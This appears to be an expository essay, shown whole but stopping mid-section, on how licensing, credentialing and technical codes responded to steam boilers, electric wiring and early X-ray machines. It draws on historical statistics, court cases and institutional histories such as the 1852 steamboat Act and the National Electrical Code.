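# How quickly professional licensing, credentialing and accreditation adapted to new general-purpose technologies

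## Licences, credentials and accreditation, and how to time their response to a technology

Governments, schools and the professions use licensing, credentialing and accreditation to decide who may do certain kinds of work and who may teach it. A surgeon, for example, needs a state licence, a degree from an approved medical school and a hospital's permission to operate. These rules are written for work that is fairly settled. When a new technology changes the work, as the boiler, the X-ray tube and the website each did, somebody has to decide whether existing licences cover the technology, whether its users need a new one, and who will train them. Some of those decisions took a few years and others took decades, and people kept using these technologies in the meantime.

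### Who controls what

An occupational licence is government permission that a person needs to do a given job lawfully. It attaches to the individual worker, unlike a restaurant's licence, which attaches to the business. In the United States, the power to license occupations belongs mostly to the states. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1889 in *Dent v. West Virginia*, a case about a state's requirement that physicians hold a licence. Each state leaves the daily work to licensing boards, which grant licences and discipline licence holders.

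Most members of US state licensing boards practise the trade they regulate. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, identified 1,790 of these boards, an average of 39 per state. State law requires a majority of practising licence holders on 85% of them, and 78% have explicit power to make rules. She left out bar associations, so the count understates how far lawyers regulate themselves. After North Carolina's dentist-run dental board told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a board controlled by active practitioners is open to antitrust suits unless the state actively supervises it.

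A licensing board polices scope of practice, the tasks that the law allows the holder of a given licence to perform. Anyone else who does those tasks for clients commits the offence of unauthorised practice. A new tool can make that boundary hard to draw. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) reproduces Nebraska's official test for when a job needs a licence. The test has four conditions: serious potential harm to the public, practitioners who work without close supervision, a scope that lawmakers can define clearly, and tasks that ordinary people do not mostly do for themselves. A machine that lets a layman do an expert's task puts the last two conditions in doubt, even where the potential harm is as great as before.

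Accreditation is formal approval of a school or course by a recognised body. Public funding or graduates' right to sit a licensing exam often depends on it. An accreditor can require every medical school to teach a new instrument, but the requirement affects patients only as students graduate, and it does not apply to doctors who have already qualified.

An American medical licence does not list operations, so a licensed doctor breaks no licensing law by attempting one he has only just learned. Instead, the hospital usually decides which procedures each doctor may perform there, by granting hospital privileges. Firms do something similar when they forbid their staff to use a computer program or require a course first.

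Professional bodies write many of the exams and codes of conduct. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying prepares the exams that state engineering boards use. ARPL, a coalition that lobbies for engineers, accountants, architects and others, argued to Wisconsin legislators that uniform standards of education, examination and experience set these professions apart. A code of conduct has less force than an exam because it binds only the body's own members unless a state or court adopts it, as most state courts have done with versions of the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers.

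### Licence, certification and registration

Paid tax preparation in the United States shows how registration, certification and licensing differ. Anyone who prepares federal returns for money must get an identification number from the IRS, the federal tax agency, and in most states needs nothing else. This is registration, which puts a preparer on a list without requiring proof of skill. Preparers may also join a voluntary yearly training programme, which comes close to certification, a credential that shows competence but that the law does not require for the work. Members of the programme may represent clients whose returns they prepared, but only before lower-level IRS staff. To represent a client in an appeal, a preparer must be an attorney, a certified public accountant or an "enrolled agent", a specialist who holds the IRS's own credential. The credential is a licence for that task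 because the preparer cannot do it without one.

The name of a credential is a poor guide to its type. In the National Governors Association's scheme, a licence restricts both the job title and the work, certification restricts only the title, and registration is compulsory for the work but protects no title. Under that scheme, a "certified nurse aide" in an American nursing home holds a licence, because nobody may do the job there without the certificate.

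The lighter forms also tend not to last. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, traced state and federal laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States eventually replaced over half of their certification and registration laws with licensing. They permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the laws in the data, and many of the repeals, such as those for horseshoers and watchmakers, came after the occupation had nearly disappeared. Any date given for a first rule should therefore come with the type of rule, since a register of X-ray owners and an exam for X-ray operators are both binding but only the exam tests competence.

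### How many workers need a licence

Carollo and colleagues estimate that licensing laws covered about 5% of American workers in 1950 and cover over 20% now. Part of the increase came from growth in jobs that were already licensed, which would have raised the share to about 12% even if states had passed no new licensing laws after 1950. These figures count everyone in jobs that the law restricts, whether or not they hold a licence.

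*Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics table based on a survey of workers, shows that 21.6% of American workers held a licence in 2025. The share was 71.3% among health practitioners and technicians, 59.8% in legal jobs and 48.3% in education, but 6.4% in computing and mathematics. Most people who build software therefore work without a licence, while many of their customers need one to do their jobs.

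Licensing rates vary widely between countries. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, compared surveys from 44 countries and found rates from 14% of workers in Denmark to 42.5% in India, with a typical country near 25%. Their figure for the United States is 28%, well above the official one, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the survey. Workers describe their own credentials, and the surveys concentrate on the formal economy, so *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, is cautious about comparisons with countries such as India and Nigeria, where much of the workforce is informal.

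Economists have two standard explanations for why licensing exists. One is that it protects consumers, who cannot easily judge a practitioner's skill before something goes wrong. The other is that it protects people already in the trade by keeping competitors out and fees up. Statistical tests give some support to both.

### Four technologies, and the forms in which professions met them

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity, and computing with the internet are the familiar examples, and artificial intelligence is the fourth.

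The response to a general-purpose technology is best timed separately for each application, because no profession encounters the whole technology. Electricity came to builders as house wiring and to doctors as the X-ray tube, and the two had different users, dangers and people in charge. A single arrival date for electricity would therefore be of little use in measuring how fast anyone responded, but a historian can date the X-ray tube's arrival in doctors' offices to within a year.

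Boards also face a new kind of question. Boilers and X-ray tubes needed competent operators, and a board or legislature could ask who should operate them. Software that drafts a will does part of a lawyer's job, so the board must also ask whether the program, or the company that sells it, is practising law.

### Timing a response

Four dates and a description are enough to compare one case with another. The first date is first use, the year people began using the technology commercially or in professional practice. The second is the first documented harm, meaning an injury, death or loss that somebody recorded and traced to the technology. The third is the first binding rule on who may use the technology or how. Binding rules include statutes, board regulations, court rules and hospitals' conditions for privileges, since a surgeon who ignores those conditions can no longer use the operating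 room. They don't include guidance or position statements, however widely read. The fourth date is general coverage, when binding rules apply in most places or to most practitioners.

Time to first rule is the number of years from first use to the first binding rule. Time to general coverage is the number of years from first use to the date of general coverage. The date of harm matters because a long wait for a rule may mean that boards ignored injuries, or only that there were none for years, and boards should be judged differently in each case. It is an imperfect marker because some harms appear late. An X-ray burn shows within weeks, but a cancer may not appear for decades.

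The description covers what users did between the dates. They may have trained themselves, taken the manufacturer's weekend course, written private standards, bought insurance or carried on as before. Without this description, the length of time between the dates is misleading, because fifteen years in which two hundred specialists used a device with care could do less damage than three years in which it had a million customers.

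The measured response time depends heavily on the starting date, as an invented example shows. An engineer patents a heat pen for burning off moles in 1988, and a clinic first charges for the treatment in 1992. In 1995 a medical journal reports that a patient's melanoma went undiagnosed because the pen had destroyed the tissue a laboratory would have examined. By 1998 a third of dermatologists own a pen. In 2000 one state restricts the pen to doctors, and by 2011 more than half the states have done so.

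| Clock starts at | Years to first rule | Years to general coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Patent (1988) | 12 | 23 |
| First paid use (1992) | 8 | 19 |
| First documented harm (1995) | 5 | 16 |
| Use by a third of dermatologists (1998) | 2 | 13 |

The measured response time depends on the starting date. A defender of the boards could count from widespread use in 1998 and report a response within two years, while a critic could count from the patent and report twelve. First paid use is a better starting point because the public's exposure begins then. Many patents never lead to a product, and the date of "widespread" use depends on where the threshold is set. The choice of end date can also distort the result. If a single hospital had set conditions in 1996 for using the pen, the time to first rule would have fallen from eight years to four, with hardly any patient better protected.

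Published figures on the spread of licensing need the same care. Carollo and colleagues found that in the early twentieth century the average occupational regulation took about 35 years to spread to 25 states, and that after 1950 it took half as long. They count from when the first state acts, so the heat pen took 11 years by their measure, which leaves out the eight years before any state acted. Their average also covers only occupations that at least half the states eventually regulated, so occupations that most states ignored do not lengthen it. States copied one another faster after 1950, but this does not show whether the first state noticed new kinds of work any sooner. The same data give some reason to doubt that it did, since regulation of new occupations usually came after a considerable lag. Congress can also speed up the spread. Federal laws that required the remaining states to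 license commercial drivers and nursing-home aides helped bring the growth from new licensing laws to its peak around 1990.

### Slowed, redirected, or used outside the rules

A rule can slow a technology, so that fewer people use it or they start later. It can also redirect the technology into a permitted form that people can keep using under certain conditions. Or people can go on using the technology outside the rules, without the safeguards the rules were meant to provide.

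All of these can happen together. After the first state restricts the heat pen, some clinics there put off buying one, while others keep theirs and have a doctor use it. A beauty salon orders a pen by post and says nothing, and some of its customers buy their own and treat themselves at home. The salon is guilty of unauthorised practice, but the customers generally are not, because licensing law governs work done for other people. This leaves a large gap when the technology is cheap enough for everyone to own.

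Governments sometimes deliberately redirect a technology early on. In a regulatory sandbox, a state waives specific laws for a supervised trial of a new product, so it permits one form of the product before it writes a general rule, if it writes one at all.

The time and money a licence requires can affect how many people work without one. R Street's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026) puts the average American requirement at 362 days of education, one state exam and almost $300 in fees. Doctors and lawyers spend years more. Hartley and Kleiner argue that workers who can't afford to enter a licensed occupation may work informally, which leaves their customers with no protection. In their data, countries with more licensing have larger informal sectors; India and Peru combine high licensing with informal employment above 70%. They acknowledge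 that the causation could also run the other way, if governments add licences to bring informal trades under control.

The three effects are not equally easy to see. If fewer clinics offer the heat pen, the rule may have slowed its use, or customers may only have moved to the salon. The usual way to find out is to compare the state with one that has no rule. Use outside the rules is the least documented, because boards list only the people they license. The evidence comes from prosecutions, accident reports and occasional surveys, so estimates are almost certainly too low.

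## Steam engines: licensing steamboat engineers and setting boiler rules

Many Americans first encountered steam power through steamboats. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful one on the Hudson River in 1807, and by the 1820s steamboats were the main carriers of people and goods on the Ohio, the Mississippi and their tributaries, which Americans then called the western rivers. Two kinds of skilled men worked each boat. Pilots steered, while engineers ran the boilers and engine but did not design them. An engineer's mistake could destroy the boat.

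On June 9, 1816, a boiler on the *Washington* burst during a trial run near Marietta, Ohio, and scalding water killed several of the crew. It was the first deadly explosion on an American steamboat. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on the western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

### Weak rules, 1817 to 1838

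Philadelphia's city council made the first attempt at a remedy in 1817. Its panel of experts recommended two safety valves on every boiler, one of them locked against tampering, and pressure tests like those for gun barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice. Alabama passed the first state inspection law in 1826, and five other western states and territories followed within about ten years. Each law applied only within its own state or territory. According to *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a thesis on the early steamboat inspectors, a boat could pass through ten states in the lower Mississippi region alone. The time to first rule was 19 years, but that rule protected very few passengers.

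Congress acted only after disasters. The *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, but a House bill on high-pressure boilers failed that session. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people at Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers exploded. This was the first time the federal government had paid for private research.

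Rivermen and inventors had several theories about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that cold water flashed into a burst of steam when it met overheated steam and metal. Many western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. The institute's investigators built a small boiler with a glass body to compare the true water level with the gauge, built a larger one of iron, and blew up others in a quarry. They found no hydrogen. Injecting water into overheated steam lowered the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further. A slow rise in pressure burst a boiler as violently as a quick one.

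In its 1836 report on explosions, the institute recommended inspection, minimum standards for safety devices and crew qualifications, and penalties. The Senate had already passed a safety bill when the *Moselle* exploded just above Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people, but the House agreed to one only after the explosion.

The 1838 Act was the first federal safety regulation, but it was a poor one. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that federal judges appointed the inspectors and that owners paid them $5 per inspection, the inspectors' only income from the job. Congress set no criteria for passing or failing a boiler. Many inspectors gave boilers only a quick look, and some committed fraud.

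Inspectors could not order a dangerous boat off the river. Under the law that the U.S. Congress passed, an owner who failed to deliver an inspection certificate forfeited the boat's licence, but he could easily get a certificate from a compliant inspector. Owners also had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", though nobody tested the engineers' skill. In January 1844 a member of Congress introduced a bill to set qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats, but Congress did not require any qualifications until 1852.

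### How a boiler failed, and who was minding it

A western steamboat's boilers were a row of iron cylinders, each about 30 feet long, set over a furnace. Wide tubes called flues carried hot gas from the fire through each cylinder toward the chimneys. The surrounding water kept the flues cool. Bernhardt puts the usual depth of water above them at one inch, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. If the water fell below the flues, the exposed iron turned red-hot and weakened, and the steam pressure could then crush the flue or tear the boiler open.

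The water level in a steamboat's boiler tended to fall at landings. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the paddle wheels stopped, but the crew kept the fires going to have steam ready for departure. Langlois and colleagues report that this is why explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. A separate pump that worked while the boat stood still, which rivermen called the "doctor", solved the problem, but most boats acquired one only in the years just before 1852.

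Many steamboat engineers had little training. The number of steamboats grew faster than the number of skilled engineers, and owners hired cheaper men who had apprenticed for as little as three months. Others in the trade called them "three-months engineers". Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain and engineer, wrote in 1830 that hardly one engineer in twenty could do the calculation for a safety valve.

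Engineers also had a practical reason to run boilers too hard. A boat that lost headway in a fast current could hit the shore or another vessel, and Bernhardt, following an older history, says that such accidents drowned many more passengers than boilers killed. An engineer who tied down his safety valve to get past a bend was accepting a higher risk of explosion to avoid a wreck. Engineers therefore learned to distrust any device that could cut their power automatically.

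### What the 1852 licence required

Skilled engineers were among the most vocal supporters of licensing. In the 1840s they formed associations in the river cities and asked Congress to examine engineers and to appoint inspectors from their own ranks. They also objected to a clause of the 1838 Act that treated any explosion as evidence of negligence. They wanted safer boats and the removal of the lower-paid men who had driven down their wages, so both standard explanations for licensing, protecting the public and protecting the incomes of those already in the trade, apply here. Many owners also supported licensing. Langlois and colleagues suggest that owners hoped to pass on some of the cost of training, or to stop rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified men.

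On August 30, 1852, the U.S. Congress passed an Act that licensed engineers and pilots on passenger steamers. A local board of two inspectors, one with knowledge of hulls and one with experience of an engineer's duties on steam vessels, examined the candidates. The customs collector, the federal district judge and a regional supervising inspector chose the local inspectors, subject to the Treasury Secretary's approval. The President appointed the nine supervising inspectors for their knowledge of steam navigation.

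An engineer had to satisfy the board about his "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience in the duties of an engineer". The board then placed him in a class and gave him a one-year certificate. For a pilot, the board inquired into his skill and trustworthiness, and his licence covered only a stated stretch of water. Each man paid $5 for his first certificate and $1 for each later one. Inspectors could revoke a licence for negligence, lack of skill or inattention, and the holder had thirty days to appeal to the supervising inspector. Anyone who worked without a licence, or employed an unlicensed engineer or pilot, owed $100 for each offence.

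Bernhardt reproduces some examination questions from about 1853. Candidates had to calculate the area of a safety valve, explain why boilers foam, say what they would do first if the water was low and the metal might be overheated, and answer a question about their drinking habits. In their first three months, Louisville's inspectors licensed 263 engineers and assistants and 176 pilots, and also certified 72 boats. That is five or six people licensed every working day, so few of the examinations can have been thorough.

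The Act also set a $100 fine for an engineer who let the water fall below three inches above the flue, except through unavoidable accident, and at least six months in prison if the boiler then exploded. If the engineer on watch on a river boat judged that a fault in the machinery made it unsafe to go on, the crew had to moor the boat. The captain could overrule him, but the captain and the owners were then liable for any resulting injury to passengers, however careful they had been.

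Inspectors also had to approve the boiler. They filled it with cold water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure, because a boiler that fails in this test leaks or splits without exploding. The working limit for a new high-pressure boiler of standard size was 110 pounds per square inch. Makers had to stamp their iron plates with their name and the quality of the metal. A boat that sailed after inspectors had refused it a certificate faced the same penalties as an unlicensed one, which gave inspectors the power they had lacked since 1838.

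Ferries, tugs, towboats and small canal steamers were exempt. Most passengers on other steamboats now travelled with licensed crews, 45 years after Fulton's first voyage and 36 years after the first deadly explosion.

### The engineers and the safety guard

Engineers accepted the examinations, but many fought the 1852 Act's requirement that boilers carry a metal alloy that melted at a set temperature and let steam escape. French law already required such alloys, but the Franklin Institute had found that steam pressure squeezed out their softer ingredients and changed the melting point. Alexander Dallas Bache, who led the experiments, proposed shielding the alloy in a tube. Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, used this principle in a patented "safety guard" that he sold for up to $150. The better models opened a valve when the alloy melted. Congress had not named Evans's guard, but in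 1854 the supervising inspectors required the shielded form, and the Treasury pressed boats to install it.

In 1854 the steamboat engineers' association in Wheeling, Virginia, called the government's alloy "a perfect FAILURE". A report by the 280-member St. Louis association cited disagreement among scientists over the melting points of alloys and evidence that the same piece might not melt at the same temperature twice. The association also argued that an automatic device might have made sense when engineers were reckless, but was unnecessary now that they were examined and licensed and faced prison for negligence. Its members also feared Evans's monopoly.

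The alloy measured heat, but some critics mistakenly judged it by pressure. James McCord, an inspector of boilers in St. Louis, complained that on some 80 boats the alloy had melted 10 to 30 pounds per square inch away from its marked pressure. William Gouge, the Treasury official behind the policy, replied that the alloy was supposed to do this. Haldeman had seen a guard go off at 150 pounds with plenty of water in the boiler, and at no more than 50 pounds when the water had sunk below the flues, which was the condition that destroyed boilers.

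The evidence on the alloy's quality favored the engineers. James Booth, the government chemist who made the alloy at the Philadelphia Mint, never produced a dependable version for the highest pressures. In trials aboard the steamboat *Reindeer* in 1856, the alloy melted at a temperature at least 10 or 15 degrees Fahrenheit too high. In 1859 the *Princess* exploded in Louisiana with a guard on every boiler. Haldeman suspected that the crew had tied the guards down, but the wreck was too badly damaged to tell.

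Some engineers wired their guards shut, and many inspectors, who came from the same trade, did little about it. In 1859 an engineer swore that a supervising inspector had told him to fill his guard with lead, but the inspector denied it. The Treasury Secretary reminded the supervising inspectors that they could not repeal an Act of Congress, but by the early 1860s the guards had gone out of use. In 1871 Congress replaced the steamboat law with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, which, by Bernhardt's account, allowed simple tin plugs.

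### Did the rules make steamboats safer?

Langlois and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the two Acts by combining Denault's counts of explosions and deaths on the western rivers with estimates of the miles that passengers and crews travelled. They published a rate for every year from 1825 to 1860. The averages of their yearly figures for each period are shown below.

| Years | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
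|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.044 | 0.24 |
| 1830–38 | 0.029 | 0.31 |
| 1839–47 | 0.010 | 0.079 |
| 1848–52 | 0.008 | 0.105 |
| 1853–57 | 0.0024 | 0.019 |
| 1858–60 | 0.0022 | 0.042 |

Explosions per mile had fallen by about four-fifths before the 1852 Act, and fell by another 70% almost immediately afterwards. Deaths fell even more sharply. Multiplying death rates by miles travelled gives 238 deaths in 1852 and 232 in the next five years combined. Traffic kept growing, by about a third between 1852 and 1860, so the Act did not visibly slow the use of steamboats.

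Deaths per mile doubled again in 1858–60, although explosions were no more frequent. Each explosion killed about 19 people on average, up from 8 in the previous five years. Bernhardt cites Denault's explanation that boats had grown larger and more crowded. One bad explosion can also change a year's death rate, so the explosion figures are a steadier measure.

In statistical tests on the yearly figures that allowed for the long downward trend, the age of the fleet and crowding, the 1852 Act was associated with about two-thirds fewer explosions and four-fifths fewer deaths. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. Langlois and colleagues also projected the old trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 Act. Explosions were 77% below that projection in 1853, but only 42% below it by 1860. On these estimates, much of the Act's benefit was in making boats safer sooner than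 they would otherwise have been.

They attribute the underlying trend to better machinery, research, and a shift from large groups of part-owners towards single owners, who had more reason to supervise their crews. They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but their evidence for this is thin. Their tests include no measure of research, and the dates fit poorly. The Franklin Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies in 1836. The Patent Office circulated 10,000 copies of long extracts in 1849, yet explosions per mile hardly changed over the next three years and then dropped sharply in 1853. The effects of rules and research are also hard to separate, because the 1852 Act turned several of the institute's findings into requirements.

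The historian John G. Burke gave a different account in 1966. He argued that Americans trusted owners' self-interest to keep passengers safe until the deaths proved them wrong, and that public anger and scientific advice then pushed Congress into regulating. After the 1838 Act, a congressional committee had also argued against relying on self-interest, noting that steamboat owners were usually groups of partners who ran their boats through agents. The number of deaths supports Burke. Although the risk per mile more than halved between 1825–29 and 1848–52, the number of people killed rose from about 18 a year to 180 because so many more were travelling.

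Explosions per mile also fell by about two-thirds between 1830–38 and 1839–47, after an Act that hardly anyone enforced. The drop after 1852 might be partly due to the doctor pump, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends, which all spread at about the same time. According to Bernhardt, Denault concluded in his 1993 thesis that nobody could show that the inspectors had reduced the rate of deaths. The joint paper a year later was more favourable to the 1852 Act. The best evidence that the Act mattered is that the drop came suddenly, in 1853, whereas new equipment usually spreads over several years. The cold-water test is a likely cause, because inspectors could apply it to every passenger boat within months and it removed weak boilers regardless of the crew's skill.

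### Boilers on land

The steamboat Acts did not cover boilers in factories and mills, but private insurers inspected some of them. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, with room for 376 passengers and more than 2,000 aboard, exploded and killed about 1,500. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year, and Design World credits its inspectors with setting high standards for building and maintaining boilers. An insurer that pays for explosions has good reason to inspect boilers and can refuse to cover bad ones, as fire insurers later did with bad wiring. But these standards bound only owners who wanted insurance. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a code for testing boilers in 1884, which was also voluntary.

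On March 20, 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The boiler had split along a lap seam, where the edge of one plate overlaps the next. The shell bends slightly at such a joint each time the pressure changes, and a crack can grow on the inner face of the overlap, where nobody can see it. Massachusetts had licensed stationary engineers, who operated factory boilers, since the 1890s, but a boiler could fail this way even if the engineer kept the water at the right level.

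The state created a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, and in 1908 the board issued binding rules for designing and building boilers. This was about a century after Oliver Evans patented his high-pressure engine in 1804. Other states began to write their own rules, and manufacturers faced the prospect of building a different boiler for each market. ASME appointed a committee in 1911 to draft a single code and published it in 1915. The code required larger boilers to have butt joints with riveted cover straps instead of lap seams. It has no legal force by itself, but one state after another adopted it as law.

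Approving a boiler and licensing its engineer protect against different failures. A maker's stamp and a pressure test can catch thin plate, poor iron and a bad design before anyone lights the fire, but they cannot stop a tired engineer from letting the water run low. A licence covers the engineer and remains his when he changes boats. Stein (1992) explains in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* that once an engineer had his certificate and class, he could hire himself out to work on a steam vessel. A board can revoke one engineer's licence after a single lapse, while a boiler rule has to cover every boiler of its kind.

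Licensing and rules about machines also give power to different people. Licensing let steamboat engineers decide who could join their trade, and some used that power harshly. In St. Louis in 1859, a supervising inspector refused to re-examine an assistant engineer who had lost his licence, even though the man pleaded that his five children had no bread. Rules about machines give power to manufacturers, insurers and design engineers, and can make the operator's judgement less important. The St. Louis association had seen that threat in the safety guard.

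On land, far more states required boilers to be approved than required their operators to be licensed. Nearly every American state now has boiler rules based on the ASME code. Massachusetts, New Jersey and Ohio still license operators of large boilers, as do some cities, but in many places an employer may give the job to anyone it considers competent.

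## Electricity: wiring codes and X-ray operators

The rules for electric lighting and X-rays developed in opposite orders. Fire insurers wrote detailed rules for wiring in 1881, almost as soon as businesses began to buy electric light. States took decades to license electricians, and some never did. Doctors gained control of medical X-rays by about 1920, yet no state examined the people who ran the machines until the 1960s.

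### How insurers governed wiring

In September 1882 Thomas Edison's company opened a central station on Pearl Street in Manhattan to supply current to customers in the surrounding blocks. Some factories and shops already ran their own generators. Electric light came from either arc lamps, in which current jumped a gap between two carbon rods, or incandescent lamps, which heated a filament inside a sealed bulb. Arc lamps could drop hot pieces of carbon. With either kind, a wire too thin for its current could get hot enough to set fire to its own covering.

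On May 6, 1881, Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurance companies, that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". According to O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year. Arc lamps, which Edison did not sell, may have caused many of them.

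The New York insurers adopted seven rules of their own that October. *NEC* (1999), an article from the electrical training company Mike Holt Enterprises, reproduces them. Wires had to have 50% more capacity than the lamps required, and two coats of approved insulation. Wires for incandescent lamps had to run at least 2½ inches apart, and wires for arc lamps at least 8 inches. Each arc lamp needed a glass globe, closed at the bottom to catch falling carbon. If the current came from outside, the building needed a shut-off where the wires entered.

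An owner who wanted electric light had to apply for the board's permission. He had to list the number and kind of lamps and the source of the current, and enclose at least three feet of the wire to be used, an electrician's estimate of the current required, and a certificate of how much the wire could carry. The rules called for "some known electrician", but nobody examined the electrician.

The board could not fine anyone, but it could enforce its rules through fire insurance contracts, because insurers set the conditions for payment. An owner who put in unapproved wiring risked losing his cover, and courts enforced such conditions strictly. In 1894 the US Supreme Court sided with an insurer over a $5,000 policy on a county courthouse in Lancaster, New Hampshire. The policy became void if mechanics altered the building without the company's permission. According to Justia, a legal database,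 the insurer owed nothing even though the alterations had not caused the fire. The case did not concern electricity, but rewiring without permission could void a policy in the same way.

Insurers also reached electricians through the owners who hired them. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which specialised in mills, insured about $700 million of property by 1896. Their booklet for members, *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus*, advised owners to add a clause to every electrical contract. The clause required the work to follow the insurers' rules and to use only fittings on an approved list, which the companies revised each quarter. An electrician who signed a contract with this clause would break it by ignoring the insurers' rules, even if he had never seen the owner's insurance policy.

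Like the boiler insurers, fire insurers could not enforce their rules on owners who did without insurance. They could move faster than legislatures because changing their terms did not require a vote, but their rules dealt mainly with fire, the loss they paid for. The federal National Bureau of Standards did not publish safety rules for employees who worked on or near electrical machines and lines until August 1914, 33 years after the New York insurers had set the distance between wires.

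### One code for the whole country

The National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted the New York rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued similar ones a month later. Other local boards and the lighting companies wrote their own. These differing rules were expensive for the lighting companies. C. H. Wilmerding, president of their trade association, complained in 1896 that they often had to throw out stock that no longer met the rules.

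He was speaking at the first meeting of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, in New York that March. The delegates heard how an earlier attempt had failed. In August 1890 insurers and electrical manufacturers had met at Cape May, New Jersey, and formed a joint bureau to write common rules. Insurers across the country generally accepted the rules, but the bureau's president never called another meeting. The insurers' inspectors then formed their own association and published a code in 1893 without the electrical industry.

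The delegates disagreed about how much a code should contain. W. J. Jenks, who had worked on the 1890 rules, wanted a short list of prohibitions, with no instructions on how to do the work. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* quotes a warning from the first meeting that costly standards would "stagnate the whole business", as the speaker believed they had in London. He added that if nobody built and wired shops, nobody would pay insurance premiums. The committee sent its draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment before settling the final text.

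The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, which architects, engineers, street railways, fire chiefs and lighting companies helped to write. It set a maximum current for each size of wire. A rubber-covered No. 14 wire, the smallest normally allowed inside a building, could carry up to 12 amperes. Nearly all the rules concerned equipment. One required "a competent man" on duty wherever generators were running, but the code included no test of his competence. Inspectors could waive some requirements in writing.

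Like the boiler code, the electrical code had no legal force until governments adopted it, as cities and states across the country did. The insurers' association sponsored it until 1911, and the National Fire Protection Association, a non-profit, has published it since.

### Testing the fittings

William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, represented the National Board at the 1896 conference. Three years earlier he had inspected electrical installations at the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, which ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. According to Brady's *129 Years*, Merrill then opened a laboratory in Chicago with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on March 24, 1894. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which published its first standard in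 1903.

In 1906 Merrill began labelling products that had passed testing. By 1923 more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried a label, according to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*. This account comes from the organisation's own histories, and a single fair without a serious fire is weak evidence for its founder's methods. But the label did change what an electrician needed to know, because he could look for a mark on a switch instead of judging how well it was made. An inspector could do the same. Testing a design costs much less than examining every person who might install it.

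### Electricians' licences

Electricians' licences are meant to prevent bad wiring, which can cause a fire even when the switch itself is sound. Massachusetts began to examine electricians in 1915, 33 years after Pearl Street opened. Other states followed at very different times, and some left licensing to their cities. A table from the State of Utah shows no state licence for individual electricians in Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana or Nevada. Florida's licences are local, though a holder who meets minimum qualifications may work statewide.

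States also differ in whom they license. According to the Missouri Division of Professional Registration's *FAQ's for Electrical Contractors*, Missouri now has a statewide licence for electrical contractors, the businesses that take on the work, but they still apply to local authorities for permits. The state does not license individual electricians. In Pennsylvania, SkillPlum's *Electrician License Requirements in Pennsylvania* (2026) found no state electricians' board among the official licensing pages and inferred that towns and cities handle licensing. An electrician may therefore need a licence in one town but not in a neighbouring one.

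The time to first rule for wiring depends on whether an insurer's condition counts as binding. If it does, there was no delay, because the New York rules came a year before the Pearl Street station. If only public rules count, the wait was longer, and it was more than thirty years for a state test of electricians' skill. In the meantime, insured buildings had the protection of approved wire, tested fittings and an inspector, which may be why many states saw little urgency in licensing.

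### X-ray machines for anyone who could pay

The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895 and soon circulated an image of the bones in his wife's hand. He produced the rays with a glass vacuum tube connected to a high-voltage source. They passed through flesh more easily than through bone, so a hand held between the tube and a photographic plate left a shadow of its skeleton. *Early Clinical Use of the X-Ray* (Howell, 2016) reports that 49 books and more than 1,000 articles on X-rays appeared within a year.

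X-ray equipment was cheap, and in the United States no rule restricted who could buy it. Many people thought the new images were a kind of photograph. As Keller notes, *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, indexed its first articles on them under "New Photography". Photographers opened X-ray studios, and showmen set up stands in the street and at the opera house. Some customers gave pictures of their bones to their sweethearts.

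In the first years of the twentieth century, independent businessmen, including chemists, engineers and electricians, owned most medical X-ray equipment, according to *History of the American Society of Radiologic Technologists*, the society's own account. Doctors often depended on them, sending them patients for both diagnosis and treatment.

### Burns, cancers and what operators knew

The first X-ray injuries came within months. Herbert Hawks, a Columbia University student, demonstrated a powerful X-ray machine in a New York department store for two or three hours a day in the summer of 1896. He had to stop after four days. His hands swelled as if sunburnt, and within two weeks the skin came off them. Herzig (2001), in *In the Name of Science*, found that most of the leading electrical, medical and scientific journals had reported such burns on their front pages by the end of that year.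 Injured patients were suing by 1902.

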